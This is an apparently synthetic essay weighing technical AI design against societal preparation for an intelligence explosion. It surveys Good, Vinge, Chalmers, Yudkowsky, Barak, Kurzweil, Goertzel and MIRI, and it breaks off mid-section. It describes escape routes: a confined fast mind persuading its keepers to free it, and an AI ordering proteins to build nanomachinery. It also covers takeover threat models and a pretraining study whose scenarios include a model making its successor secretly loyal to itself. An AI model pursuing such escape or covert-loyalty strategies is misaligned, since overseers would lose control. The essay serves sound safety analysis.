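# Social preparation or technical design: which matters more for a good intelligence explosion

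## The intelligence explosion and the two ways to influence it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI much faster than human researchers could. The singularity is an older, looser name for this event and the changes in human life that follow. Nobody has seen a complete intelligence explosion, and people disagree about whether one will happen. If one does happen, there are broadly two ways to influence how it turns out. The first is technical design, in which developers train or build AI systems to be safe. The second is societal preparation, in which people work on themselves, their laws and their institutions.

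For decades, the choice between social preparation and technical design was a question for philosophers and novelists. By 2026, leading AI companies were using their existing AI systems to do part of the research on new ones, and some had paused training to repair their safeguards. Companies and governments now have to decide which work to prioritize, and they may not have long to decide.

### Good's argument and its condition

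The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He drafted the paper in 1963, and later writers usually date it to 1965. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

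That condition is odd because Good expects the machine to tell us how to control it, so it has to be cooperative before we know how to do that. Someone has to design it to be cooperative, or it has to turn out that way by luck. People also have to believe the machine's instructions and carry them out.

Good's other writings support both approaches. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought that the explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which is a task for designers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) still wanted machines with the right motives, but he also expected them to cause unemployment and overpopulation, and thought the machines would have to suggest political and economic remedies. He also wanted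 there to be only one such machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) quotes Good's passage but ends the quotation just before the condition. He points out that the explosion follows from the premises only if we also assume that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If each generation of machines is 10 percent better than the last, ability passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains halve instead (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), ability levels off about a fifth above where it began. Chalmers finds the assumption plausible, though he considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

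Chalmers adds the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build better ones, such as a war, a shortage, lack of interest, or active prevention. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. For example, a state can forbid the work, or a designer can build a machine that isn't motivated to create a successor.

### Vinge's doubts about control

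In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) accepted Good's account of a runaway increase in machine intelligence but not his reassurance about it. He wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

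Vinge thought governments could not prevent an intelligence explosion by banning the machines that would cause it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban only ensures that somebody else gets the machines first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, whose consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

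Eric Drexler, who wrote about the limits of future technology, had proposed keeping the machine locked up and examining its results before using them. Vinge answers with a thought experiment in which you are shut in your house with limited access to data, and your keepers think a million times more slowly than you do. A year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Over several such years, you could surely produce some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. The prisoner in this example is only faster than its keepers, and Vinge expects a mind that is better in kind to be stranger still. He remarks that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

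The remaining option is to build rules into the machine, such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge argues that rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous machine.

If Vinge is right, confinement fails because of what the machine can do, while bans and built-in rules fail because people compete. Those last two objections wouldn't apply to a society that could restrain its own competition, so a good part of his pessimism about machine design is pessimism about society. He asserts more than he argues that competition will win.

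He leaves some room for influence. Small actions can have large effects, and "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", although it may be unclear which action is the right one. He suggests what he calls intelligence amplification. Researchers would put more effort into networks, interfaces and teams of people and computers, so that superhuman ability grows out of human minds instead of appearing in a separate machine.

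### What the terms cover

Technical design is everything that developers do to the AI system itself, in training or construction, to make it safe. Its usual goal is alignment, which means that the system pursues what its developers or users intend. Alignment does not guarantee safety, because an aligned system does harm if the people it serves intend harm. Designers can also make a system safer without changing its goals, for instance by leaving out a dangerous ability.

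Societal preparation is all the changes people make to themselves, their laws and their institutions so that the outcome is good. It includes governance, resilience and personal readiness. Governance is the rules and agreements on who may build or use which AI systems, and under what conditions, such as licensing laws and treaties. Resilience is society's ability to avoid, withstand and repair harm from AI systems that already exist. For example, a resilient hospital can keep treating patients while an automated attack has its network down. Personal readiness is the values, understanding and state of mind that people bring to the change, and it is the hardest part to legislate for or measure.

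Much of the work on both sides aims to prevent loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The worry is older than Good's paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. It need not happen suddenly. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe a gradual version in which people pass more and more decisions to machines, until replacing the machines becomes too difficult even if they no longer serve anyone. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks.)

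The more slowly AI's abilities rise, the more time engineers and legislators have to notice and correct mistakes. A hard takeoff is a rise to far superhuman ability within days or months, and a soft takeoff spreads the rise over years or decades. Writers draw the line in different places. Sotala and Yampolskiy count a rise over a few years as hard, because even that might be too short for society to react. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a hypothetical slow case in which people have fifty years alongside machines of roughly human ability to test and retest the programming and to build institutions.

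A soft takeoff is also risky, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that it leaves room for many competing AI systems, and that the ones least constrained by human values might prevail. A soft takeoff can also become a hard one. As long as human insight is the bottleneck, development can be at most twice as fast as it was originally when people do half the work, but up to a hundred times as fast when they do only 1 percent.

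### Two earlier classifications

Chalmers divides constraints on an AI into internal ones, which concern its structure, and external ones, which concern its relations with people. An internal constraint might leave out autonomy, so that the system answers questions but has no goals of its own. He expects this to be unstable, because somebody will eventually build autonomous systems. Another might instead shape the system's values, by direct programming or by rewarding some actions during learning, but those values are hard to preserve through every later generation of machines. He also describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first systems place a strong negative value on creating further systems, so that people can study each generation before they allow the next.

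Chalmers's main external constraint is a virtual world from which nothing can leak. A strictly leakproof world is impossible or pointless, because observing a system lets information out, and a system nobody can observe is useless. A superintelligence that could talk to its keepers would persuade them to release it if it wanted to. Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for early systems, which an imperfect barrier may contain for a while.

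Both of Chalmers's classes of constraints belong mainly to technical design, because developers build both the mind and its enclosure. Getting developers to accept the constraints is a social matter. Chalmers notes that financial, intellectual and military competition may push them to ignore the constraints, but he largely sets this problem aside.

Sotala and Yampolskiy include that missing half in their survey. They sort proposals into societal proposals, external constraints and internal constraints, and they describe both kinds of constraint as design. Their societal proposals range from doing nothing, through integrating AI with society, regulating research and enhancing human abilities, to giving up the technology altogether. Regulation and relinquishment are governance. Integration includes different kinds of proposal. The economist Robin Hanson suggests a legal order that both people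 and machines have reason to uphold. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's proposal is almost entirely about personal readiness. He thinks the best protection for now is to foster good values in society, so that the machines will reflect them.

They judge that integration is not enough on its own. Somebody has to restrain the machines that never adopt cooperative values, and in the long run only other powerful machines could do that, so integration requires a way to build safe ones. They therefore prefer to concentrate on safe design. But they also stress that making some AI systems safe is not enough. A solution must ensure that nearly all of them are safe or unable to do great damage, and no designer can ensure that for a competitor's machine.

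### Four measures on the boundary

Asking who acts and what changes as a result helps to classify a measure as social preparation or technical design, but the two answers don't always put it in the same category.

A law that requires safety audits before a company may release a model is a form of governance, since a legislature passes it and a regulator enforces it. But if the law works, it changes the model itself, because the company has to retrain it until it passes. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose proposal Sotala and Yampolskiy list as societal, wanted laws that would oblige makers to program their machines to be safe and subservient. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, called for a political movement to regulate machines' motives. Such measures use social means to achieve a technical goal. They also depend on the available tests. If auditors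 cannot tell a safe model from one that merely behaves well during the audit, the law does little to make models safer. An audit law counts as both social preparation and technical design, which makes it hard to total the two categories separately and compare them.

Limiting access to vetted users is a governance measure, even if engineers run the scheme and software enforces it, because it changes who can use the model and leaves the model itself the same. It can also add to resilience if the vetted users repair weak software before attackers find it. It does little when the danger comes from the model itself, and it loses most of its effect once somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run and modify it.

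A pause in training does not change the existing model, so the value of the pause depends on what people do with the time. Researchers might use it to find out why a model misbehaves, in which case a social decision serves a technical end, or a parliament might use it to write a law. In Chalmers's cautious explosion, designers would create a similar delay by technical means. They would make the machine reluctant to go on, so that people could decide whether to continue.

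Training a model to refuse orders to help with a coup is technical design, because it changes the model, but its purpose is political. Anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed soldiers and officials to obey, and where AI systems take over that work, their refusal has to replace the refusal of people. Developers must also decide what counts as a coup, which requires constitutional law more than engineering. The training also complicates the idea of alignment, because a model that refuses an order is less aligned from the point of view of the user who gave it. Its developers may want it to refuse, but then the protection depends on them, and they could be the ones giving the order.

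## The argument that safety must be built into the system

Some people think technical design matters far more than anything society does, because nobody could correct a badly designed machine once it was far more capable than its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and detailed version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter drafted in 2006. In 2000 he had co-founded a small research institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would make a machine more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of giving machines the right goals. He called a machine with the right goals a Friendly AI.

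The argument has four premises, although Yudkowsky doesn't number them:

1. AI's abilities may rise too fast for institutions to react.
2. People cannot use outside force to hold a system that is far more capable than they are.
3. A small error in such a system's goals can be fatal, whoever owns it.
4. Anyone who can give a system any values they choose can also give it fair ones, so the hard part is technical.

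If the rise is fast and force is useless, nobody can repair a mistake afterwards. If small errors are also fatal, a machine needs the right goals before it becomes powerful. But this doesn't yet show that technical design matters more than societal preparation, since a well-designed machine might still serve an unjust owner. The argument needs the premise about fair values to reach that conclusion.

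### Whether institutions would have time to react

Yudkowsky imagines a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, so it fits more than 19,000 years of thinking into a week. It works out how to design proteins, emails its designs to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses the results to build microscopic machinery. It spends much of the week waiting for deliveries, but once the machinery works, events happen at the machine's pace. Yudkowsky says he thought up this scenario himself, and he suspects that a faster thinker would find a better route.

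In his debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead. He expected progress to spread across many firms that trade with and copy one another. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) doubts that there will be one decisive moment. AI systems do graduate-level work in some subjects and middle-school work in others, and industries adopt them at different rates. He suspects that people will recognize the arrival of general AI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, includes the possibility that the gains from self-improvement fizzle out.

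Gradual progress can still be too fast. Barak's example is aviation, which took fifty years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold and had one easily measured goal, to land safely. He thinks AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to the equivalent of spaceships in a decade, with far more ways to go wrong. Forethought also expects self-improvement to speed up progress in AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research or companies' own deliberations.

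Yudkowsky's argument holds even if a sudden rise is uncertain. A plan that assumes slow progress fails completely if progress is fast, whereas he thinks technical work for the fast case should still help in the slow one. This is a reason to start early, but early work may turn out to be useless. MIRI began a large research push in 2017, and by the end of 2020 its director, Nate Soares, judged that it had largely failed. Barak expects future systems to be scaled-up versions of current ones, so he doubts any safety method that shows no sign of working on current models. If he is right, researchers can't do much of the useful technical work long in advance, though legislators can still start early on institutions that take decades to build.

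### Whether outside force could hold the machine

Vinge and Chalmers both expected a superintelligent machine to talk its way out of confinement. Yudkowsky compares us to wolves, which can't understand how a gun works or how humans came to invent one. He therefore asks designers to assume that the machine can do anything, and to consider the design wrong if the machine would then hurt people.

That is a sensible standard for designers, and engineers likewise build bridges to carry more than the expected load. It is less helpful for deciding what to do about weaker machines, which people will meet first. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful system it could build safely. The task is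 to keep the frontier inside the range. Developers can widen the range by working on a system's motives or restricting its options, and other people can help by making the world better able to withstand it.

In Carlsmith's picture, people have to control weaker AI systems long enough to get useful work out of them, including research on how to align stronger ones, but nobody has to control a superintelligence by force. Barak doubts that the alignment research will arrive in time. He thinks that by the time an AI system can do superhuman safety research, companies will already have built AI deeply into the economy, including in places where it can do great harm.

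Yudkowsky's own answer is that even if careful developers cap their machines at a safe level of ability, somebody else will eventually build an uncapped one. The capped machines help only if they are strong enough to defeat the uncapped machine or keep people from building it. So outside force may work for a while on the systems of developers who are willing to use it. How long it works depends on whether anybody can restrain the other developers, which is a matter of governance.

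### Whether a small error would be fatal

A machine that can rearrange matter on a large scale is dangerous unless its goals specifically take account of people. Yudkowsky stresses that it could be dangerous without hating anyone, because people are made of atoms that it may use for something else.

He distinguishes two ways of getting the goals wrong. In a philosophical failure, the designers build what they meant to build, but it turns out to be a bad idea. In a technical failure, the machine doesn't work the way they think it does. His example is a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network sorted the test photographs correctly, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographers had taken all the tank pictures in cloudy weather. A network built the same way for a charitable purpose would have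 had the same flaw.

Barak argues that humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence, because the harm an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has perhaps fifty nuclear bombs and probably chemical and biological weapons. That arsenal might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other states are stronger.

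He then treats intelligence, roughly, as computing power that people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. At present, the world spends far more on keeping the peace than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on breaking it. AI would multiply what both sides could do with the same money. It might help attackers more, but Barak sees no reason to think their advantage would be unlimited. Very large attacks may also require disproportionately more resources, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He adds that defenders have often been the side short of intelligence, as at Pearl Harbor. He expects aligned systems to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give governments time to prepare, and he thinks the COVID-19 pandemic showed that governments can act quickly.

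Barak concedes that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if it had no rivals. His argument therefore depends on a demanding condition, that there are many such systems and the aligned ones are dominant. Companies train their systems by similar methods, whereas North Korea and its rivals have no such common origin. A fault in one AI system may therefore be present in most of them, and systems that share the attacker's fault would be no use as defenders.

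Yudkowsky also expects attack to be easier than defence. Armies had guns centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion, so states protect themselves by threatening to retaliate. Threats work on North Korea's rulers partly because they want to survive, but may not work on a machine that can hide copies of itself or has no interest in surviving. A reader commented on Barak's post that the number of people one malicious person can kill seems to have grown with technology, and that superintelligence would speed technology up.

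Barak wants designers to build a machine that follows detailed specifications and fills the gaps as an ordinary person would find reasonable, rather than one that loves humanity and works out for itself what would be best for us. There is a precedent for such long specifications in American law, which runs to hundreds of thousands of pages and has courts to settle the contradictions. A small error in the specifications needn't be fatal if the machine lets people amend them. A flaw in the machine's willingness to comply would be much worse, and Barak admits that nobody yet knows how to make compliance reliable enough for the most dangerous uses.

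The claim that small errors are fatal is therefore most convincing for a machine that pursues a fixed goal and has no equals. If there are many machines, survival also depends on who controls the computing power and how much of it they use for defence, which engineers can't settle by themselves.

### Whether designers would choose fair values

Even a machine without errors needs a goal. Once designers can give it any goal they like, a fair one may take little more engineering than a selfish one. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a fair goal. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. He hoped this would give people less reason to fight over who programs the machine, because the programmers' wishes would get no special weight.

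However, people who can give a machine fair values may not want to. Barak accepts that somebody could write a specification telling a machine to do as much harm as possible. Builders who adopt Yudkowsky's proposal would also be choosing it for everyone else. Hibbard, who wanted a political movement to regulate machines' motives, argued with Yudkowsky in 2003 about how much to leave to the designers.

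The computer engineer Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that MIRI's old plan to build a Friendly AI would have been a bad one even if alignment had been easy. A small team working quickly and in secret would have needed a sane and moral way to decide how to govern the result, and he finds it implausible that the team could have had one. He also doubts that it could have checked its own work reliably. In cryptography, a much simpler and better understood problem than alignment, it has sometimes taken years for anyone to find a wrong assumption in a published security proof, even though other experts had every incentive to look for flaws.

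Two commenters on Dai's post defended the plan. One agreed that governance and extreme concentration of power were serious concerns and thought nobody should build such a machine. But if somebody was going to build one anyway, the commenter argued, it might be right for a team with a properly aligned design to build it first. The other doubted that a more democratic project, a kind of CERN for AI, would do any better, because some of its staff would still be able to seize enormous power and it would still expose the world to a risk most people don't want.

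Both replies may be right that the plan is the least bad option, but neither gives a reason to expect that whoever solves the technical problem will also choose fair values. That expectation is the weakest of the four premises. Without it, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that good technical design may be necessary for a good outcome but isn't sufficient.

### Strategies for a few people, a majority or everyone

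Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for concentrating on design, since he thought a few people might be able to do it. His chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs enough money, talent and determination in one place. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature or an electorate, and can work despite some defectors. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses to go along, and Yudkowsky considered such strategies unworkable.

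He thinks majoritarian strategies can sometimes work, but that they take decades and that history books mostly record the movements that had some effect. He writes that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing global politics.

The possible strategies depend on what the machines can do to people and to each other. If the first machine can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of friendly machines can protect people from a hostile minority, then it is enough for most developers to build safe machines. In that case, researchers can learn from one another's successes, and the law can penalize those whose machines cause damage. This is close to the world Barak describes.

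Suppose instead that the first machine past some threshold of ability can either destroy humanity or protect it from every later machine. Then one group has to get the design right on its first attempt, before anyone less careful finishes. Yudkowsky planned for this case because he thought intelligence would most likely increase in sharp jumps. In the worst case, a hostile machine can destroy humanity and no friendly machine can stop people from building one. Survival would then require everyone to hold back, and he thought humanity would be doomed. He also thought that people could not choose which case was true, just as they could not choose the speed of light.

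In 2013 he was still planning for a small group. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". He wanted to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems, and to find the money to pay them.

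Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, and Anna Salamon wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) for a wider group of researchers. They recommended that AI safety research outpace AI capability research, so that people can build a safe superhuman machine before they can build an unsafe one. The order in which the two become possible matters more than the date, so if safety research needs thirty years and capability research needs twenty, delaying capability research by ten years helps as much as speeding up safety research by ten.

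The two halves of this advice require very different amounts of cooperation. A single donor can pay for more safety research, but delaying capability research requires restraint from competing companies and states. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2008, when he called speeding up a good technology a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one a difficult majoritarian strategy. He thought halting a technology usually required unanimity.

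In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) discusses the idea of putting protective technologies first. The term "differential technological development" comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but the idea is older. Nielsen had earlier proposed restating the alignment problem as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with differential technological development. The whole of society would then share a task that had been a priority for researchers.

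### Why MIRI now wants an international halt

MIRI has since given up on the idea that a small group could solve the problem in time. Its January 2024 strategy update put policy and public communication ahead of research. According to the update, as quoted by Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for instance by copying human brains into computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. Others at MIRI had more hope for technical work, and the institute continued it on a smaller scale.

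According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute made the change because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to slow AI down for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), Gretta Duleba writes that the aim is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for the general public. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues described one possible agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research until development could proceed without catastrophic risks.

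The institute still makes most of its old argument, though it may seem to have changed sides. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI "using present methods". If a mistake would be fatal and nobody knows how to avoid one, people shouldn't build the machine yet. Yudkowsky's chapter had already called this excellent advice. Aaron Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, wants a treaty partly to gain time for developing AI safely. Any superintelligence built after a halt would still need a safe design.

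Pessimism about technical design can lead people to political work, even if they agree with optimists about how dangerous a badly designed machine would be. Suppose researchers have a probability *e* of solving alignment in time. If they fail, only a lasting halt, which has probability *h*, prevents disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is then *e* + (1 − *e*)*h*. For someone who puts *e* at 80 percent, each percentage point added to *h* raises that chance by 0.2 points. For someone who puts *e* at 5 percent, each point raises it by 0.95 points, nearly five times as much.

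The formula leaves out how hard it is to raise *h*. In January 2024, MIRI thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but still more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of. Since it rated all of these chances as poor, someone a little more hopeful about technical work could reasonably reverse the ranking.

So the call for a halt follows from the premises about speed, force and error, and from the added premise that nobody is likely to solve alignment in time. MIRI has, however, abandoned the local strategy. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that a few good designers might succeed without everyone else's cooperation. MIRI now needs the cooperation of the major powers' governments, and it is asking them for the kind of measure that he once said usually needs unanimity.

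How many governments a halt needs depends on what it takes to build a superintelligence. If it takes huge numbers of specialized chips, inspectors could look for them, and the few states with enough chips might be able to enforce a halt. A MIRI memo, updated in October 2026, collects statements since at least 2017 in which China has signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance, though that is much less than agreeing to stop. Scher also acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling benign AI work from dangerous work.

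One of the plan's defenders in the discussion under Dai's post believes it takes mostly ideas. If so, people can keep looking for those ideas without many chips, and the halt only delays the outcome. The proposed agreement covers research as well as training, but enforcing a research ban is much harder than counting chips.

Somebody would also have to decide when the halt could end, and MIRI expects regulators to find it difficult to tell when it is safe to proceed. Soares expects his alternative, enhancing people, to be less risky and easier to judge, which would partly avoid this difficulty. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued against waiting for enhanced humans. He compared enhancement to scaling up a bird to the size of a 747 when building the aircraft from scratch would be easier, and he feared that AI would arrive first. A long enough halt would answer his objection about timing.

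Enhanced people might not be safe either. The commenter who believes that superintelligence takes mostly ideas points out that today's geniuses have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so more geniuses might bring the same outcome sooner. Carlsmith doubts that human motives are as reassuring as they seem. He suggests that people have been able to live with one another's motives largely because society limits what any one person can do, and that a sufficiently enhanced person might escape those limits.

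## The argument that people's values and readiness shape the outcome

Yudkowsky's argument is about the machine and the few people who design it. Other writers think the outcome also depends on what everyone else values, how well their institutions work and how well they understand what is happening. Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel hold versions of this view, and both want people to build superhuman AI.

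### Kurzweil's case for working on institutions

After Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned that AI could threaten civilization, Kurzweil argued in a 2014 essay in Time that the most important way to keep AI safe was to "work on our human governance and social institutions". He thought ethical guidelines and encrypted safeguards against unauthorized use would also help.

He wrote that a billion or two people already had AI in their hands, and he expected it to enhance virtually everyone's mental abilities within a decade. He therefore foresaw conflicts between groups of people, each enhanced by AI, rather than the conflicts shown in films, where one or two groups fight for control of "the AI" or the AI fights everybody. He added that people have become much better at avoiding violent conflict, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker, who found that the rate of death in war had fallen by a factor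 of hundreds in six centuries.

But a billion people can use a model that a single company trained, and using it gives them little say in how it behaves. Violence has also declined slowly compared with how soon Kurzweil expected human-level AI, which he forecast for 2029. If the death rate in war fell two-hundredfold over six hundred years at a steady pace, it would fall by only about 12 percent in the fifteen years between his forecast and that date.

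In his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that no purely technical strategy would work, because a greater intelligence can get around safeguards designed by a lesser one. This is a good argument against trying to confine a machine, but not against Yudkowsky's proposal, since a machine with the right goals would have no reason to evade safeguards. Kurzweil's conclusion that people should work on society instead also depends on machines taking on the values of the society around them.

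### Goertzel on changing people

Goertzel has come closer to saying that people themselves must change, though he used to doubt that they could. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asked how to bring about a good "Transcension", his word for a fundamental change in life and mind caused by technology, whether quickly or slowly. He saw three possibilities: our choices may lead to very different futures, every path may end in the same state, or we may join a domain that other minds already occupy. Preparing for a good Transcension makes sense only in the first case, which Vinge assumed when he wrote of initial conditions. Goertzel had no idea how to judge which possibility was most likely.

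He also worried that people would destroy themselves with nanotechnology or genetic engineering. He was "highly skeptical" of one remedy, changing human culture and psychology to weaken people's impulse to destroy. He thought dishonesty, violence and narrow-mindedness came from human biology, so education would not remove them. He had more hope of altering the brain physically, or of putting AI systems in charge of the dangerous technologies. A small group could build such a system even if most people disliked the idea, whereas brain modification would have to spread through a population in which many people objected. This is very close to Yudkowsky's preference for local strategies.

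His plan nevertheless included public education. Researchers would first study AI systems below human level, then present their findings to everyone and teach the ideas to as many people as possible. If self-improving AI looked too dangerous, they would build a stable AI "steward", a little smarter than people, to block dangerous technologies while research continued slowly. If the danger looked acceptable, they would build self-improving systems as fast as they could and give them good values.

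The education was meant to win consent. Goertzel thought nobody could guarantee that people would still be able to live on Earth as they do now. That left three options: lie about it, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against their will. He chose persuasion, partly because he valued choice and partly because a project people accept is more likely to succeed.

Twenty years later, Goertzel asked for much more in *The Consciousness Explosion* (Goertzel and Montes, 2024), which presents the singularity as a change in experience as well as in technology. According to the book's description, humanity can prosper only if it rapidly develops its compassion, ethics and consciousness along with its machines, and the book offers readers tools to cope and thrive.

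Goertzel discussed what this might involve with the physician and meditation teacher Daniel Ingram on The Mindplex Podcast, which ended in February 2025. Ingram's advice starts with ordinary ethics, such as sleeping enough, treating people decently, and feeding the hungry instead of building weapons. He then recommends training in concentration and in what Buddhists call wisdom, a lasting change in how a person relates to impermanence and the self. Goertzel wanted to awaken a large part of the population before AI reached human level, which he expected within three to ten years. He pointed out that this would have to happen much faster than the spread of yoga or Zen in the West. His co-host said her doctor had prescribed yoga for her, but Goertzel noted that this came about sixty years after its introduction.

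Better people might lead to a better outcome in three ways, which neither Kurzweil nor Goertzel separates. AI systems may learn from what people write and do. Well-prepared people may choose better among the available systems. And calmer, better-informed people may do less harm when their lives are disrupted. Each of these could be true even if the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

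### What AI systems learn from people

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. In post-training, developers train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Much of what people have written about AI describes machines that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. A model trained on this writing and then told that it is an AI assistant might behave like those machines.

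Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch on different texts. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile references to other intelligent non-humans such as the computer HAL 9000, using a filter that flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary text with about 1 percent artificial documents added, including news articles, research papers and science fiction written by other AI systems for the experiment. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing the misaligned action for one model and the aligned action for the other.

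The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so that they could see whether any effect carried over to new situations. The models chose the misaligned action this often before post-training:

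| What the model read | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit remained after post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The added documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers also don't need to include the documents from the start of training. Without the standing instruction, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was 13.2 percent when the documents appeared throughout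 the training data and 15.2 percent when they appeared only in the last 1 percent.

This is good evidence that text about AI can change what a small model chooses in a written scenario, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do. Choosing between two described actions is very different from carrying out a plan over several days, which these models couldn't do. Tice and colleagues did not use the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on, so a company's later training might remove the effect. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so they couldn't repeat the runs to measure how much results vary by chance. Their method also failed to prevent a known fault in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples misbehaves much more widely.

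The results also give people little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model slightly worse on scenarios like those in the documents and no worse on others. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour that it can recognize. The damage did last when the researchers added such documents only late in pretraining. But many of the documents that helped most describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and writing those requires discussing the harm.

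The difference between the ordinary model and the filtered one is the result most relevant to Kurzweil's claim about society. Removing what people had written about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, so that writing does seem to have made the ordinary model worse. But the filter also removed neutral and friendly discussion, so we can't conclude from the experiment what would happen if people simply wrote about AI more hopefully.

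The larger improvement came from documents that a research team generated and added to the training data. A company could do the same without anybody else becoming kinder or wiser, so this counts as technical design. The experiment also varied only descriptions of AI. Kurzweil hopes that machines will pick up the values people actually live by, and a test of that would have to vary how people in the training text treat one another.

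### How people choose among systems

People can also influence the outcome through what they buy, vote for, or agree to work on. This helps only if they have more than one system to choose from, can tell which is safer, and their choice affects the more dangerous one. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. If a million customers switch to a careful company's assistant, they reduce a careless rival's income but don't affect a system that an army builds for itself.

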